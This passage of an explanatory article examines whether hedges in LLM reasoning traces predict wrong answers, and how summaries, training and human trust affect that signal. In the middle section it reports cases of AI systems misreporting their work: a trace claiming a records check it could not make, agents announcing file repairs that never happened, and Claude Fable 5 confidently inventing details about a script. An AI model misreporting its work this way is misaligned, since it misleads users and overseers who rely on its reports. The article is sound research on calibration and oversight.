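The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when counts are small. They overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference could easily be chance. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its approximate margin of error is:

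1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 140) = 0.149

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, by between 5 and 35 percentage points. With only 50 questions in the same proportions, the margin of error would double to 30 points, and the test could not rule out that hedges are useless or even misleading. Even in the larger test, hedges accompanied only 33 of the 82 errors, and more than a third of the unhedged answers were wrong.

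Even if all 20 answers without a hedge in a small sample are right, the true error rate could still be about 14%. There is no equally simple formula for the uncertainty in an AUROC, so researchers often resample the questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the AUROC thousands of times. Meyer and colleagues did this 2,000 times to see whether averaging stated confidence with agreement helped DeepSeek. With only nine errors, the effect on AUROC could have been anything from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.09.

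Hard questions can produce both hedges and errors, so anyone choosing between several answers to the same question should also compare hedged and unhedged attempts at it.

Meyer and colleagues warn that an update to a commercial model can change both its accuracy and its calibration. Users should therefore retest the model on the same questions after every update, and after any change to the effort setting or summary format. If the share of hedged answers drops from 30% to 10% while accuracy stays the same, the old error rates for hedged and unhedged answers no longer apply.

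### What breaks the signal

Summarizing a trace makes it easier to read but may also remove its warnings. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning text. Those who saw summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces found them easier to follow than those who saw the raw traces did. Someone summarizing the hesitant Port Carrow trace would naturally keep 1878 and drop "It could be later". The loss probably varies by provider, since *SELFDOUBT* found hedges far less often in summaries from Claude and Grok than in those from Gemini.

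Training can also remove hedges. Long traces cost money, so developers have a reason to reward short ones or discourage words such as "wait" and "maybe". Lotfi and colleagues showed that penalizing such words can shorten traces without reducing accuracy. This makes answers cheaper, but it can leave fewer warnings of the remaining errors.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, and hedges in 24 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. Training then removes three quarters of the hedges without correcting any answers, leaving six hedged wrong answers and three hedged right ones. Hedged answers are still wrong two thirds of the time, but hedges now accompany only 15% of the errors instead of 60%, and the error rate among unhedged answers has risen from 25% to 37%. A reader who had learned to trust unhedged answers would accept more wrong ones without noticing, because hedged answers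 are wrong as often as before.

A model can also claim a check it never made. The claimed check of harbor records in the trace that sounds certain must be false, because the model had no tools. An unexplained "I have verified this" is harder to judge, since models can do some computation without writing it down. It is best treated as a claim without evidence.

Such claims are easier to test when AI agents work on files. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten repairs that agents had announced as done. In three cases, nobody had modified the file after the announcement, so the repair either never happened or was older than the claim. In two others, the repair was in a different file from the one named. Ten cases are too few to estimate a general rate. The auditors' checks also needed verifying, since one of the original failing verdicts could not be reproduced.

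*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but made up details about what one of the project's scripts did. It stated these details as confidently as the measured numbers, so its tone didn't show which claims were false. The author noticed inconsistencies and found the inventions by going back to the source documents. The model then admitted them.

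### How people respond to traces and hedges

Even a good signal helps only if people use it well. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of answers that come with a model's usual explanation, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Palod and colleagues then tested reasoning traces directly. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and each of the five groups had 25 people:

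| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation in favor of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and did so equally often with and without a trace. This contradicts the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but traces were also no visible help in rejecting wrong answers. Differences between these groups have a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so most of the differences in the table, including the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments, could be due to chance.

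Whether people found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. People who rated a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, but their judgments were right only 55.8% of the time. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reported a similar mismatch among 50 participants, who preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a set of subproblems but spotted planted errors more easily in plain step-by-step text. They also placed high trust in reasoning in the formats they liked and had little willingness to verify it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers who overlook an error trust the flawed reasoning nearly as much as reasoning without errors.

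Explanations and confidence figures can also make people more confident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer and stated confidence improved their accuracy from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their own confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%. Citations seem to help more. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. It also describes a 400-person trial in which disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty reduced overreliance in some cases but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

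Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, give the clearest evidence on hedges, although their task was a puzzle rather than recall. A person told GPT-4.1 which piece to place, and 210 participants read the exchange and decided whether to accept the model's move. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to rely on the model's message:

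| Model's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The precise description helped because people could compare it with the instruction, much as a reader can look up a new fact in a trace. Adding hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, chose where to put them. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 7 points fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also 19 points fewer right ones. On these moves, the model's uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.5), so its hedges made people more cautious without showing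 them which moves to doubt.
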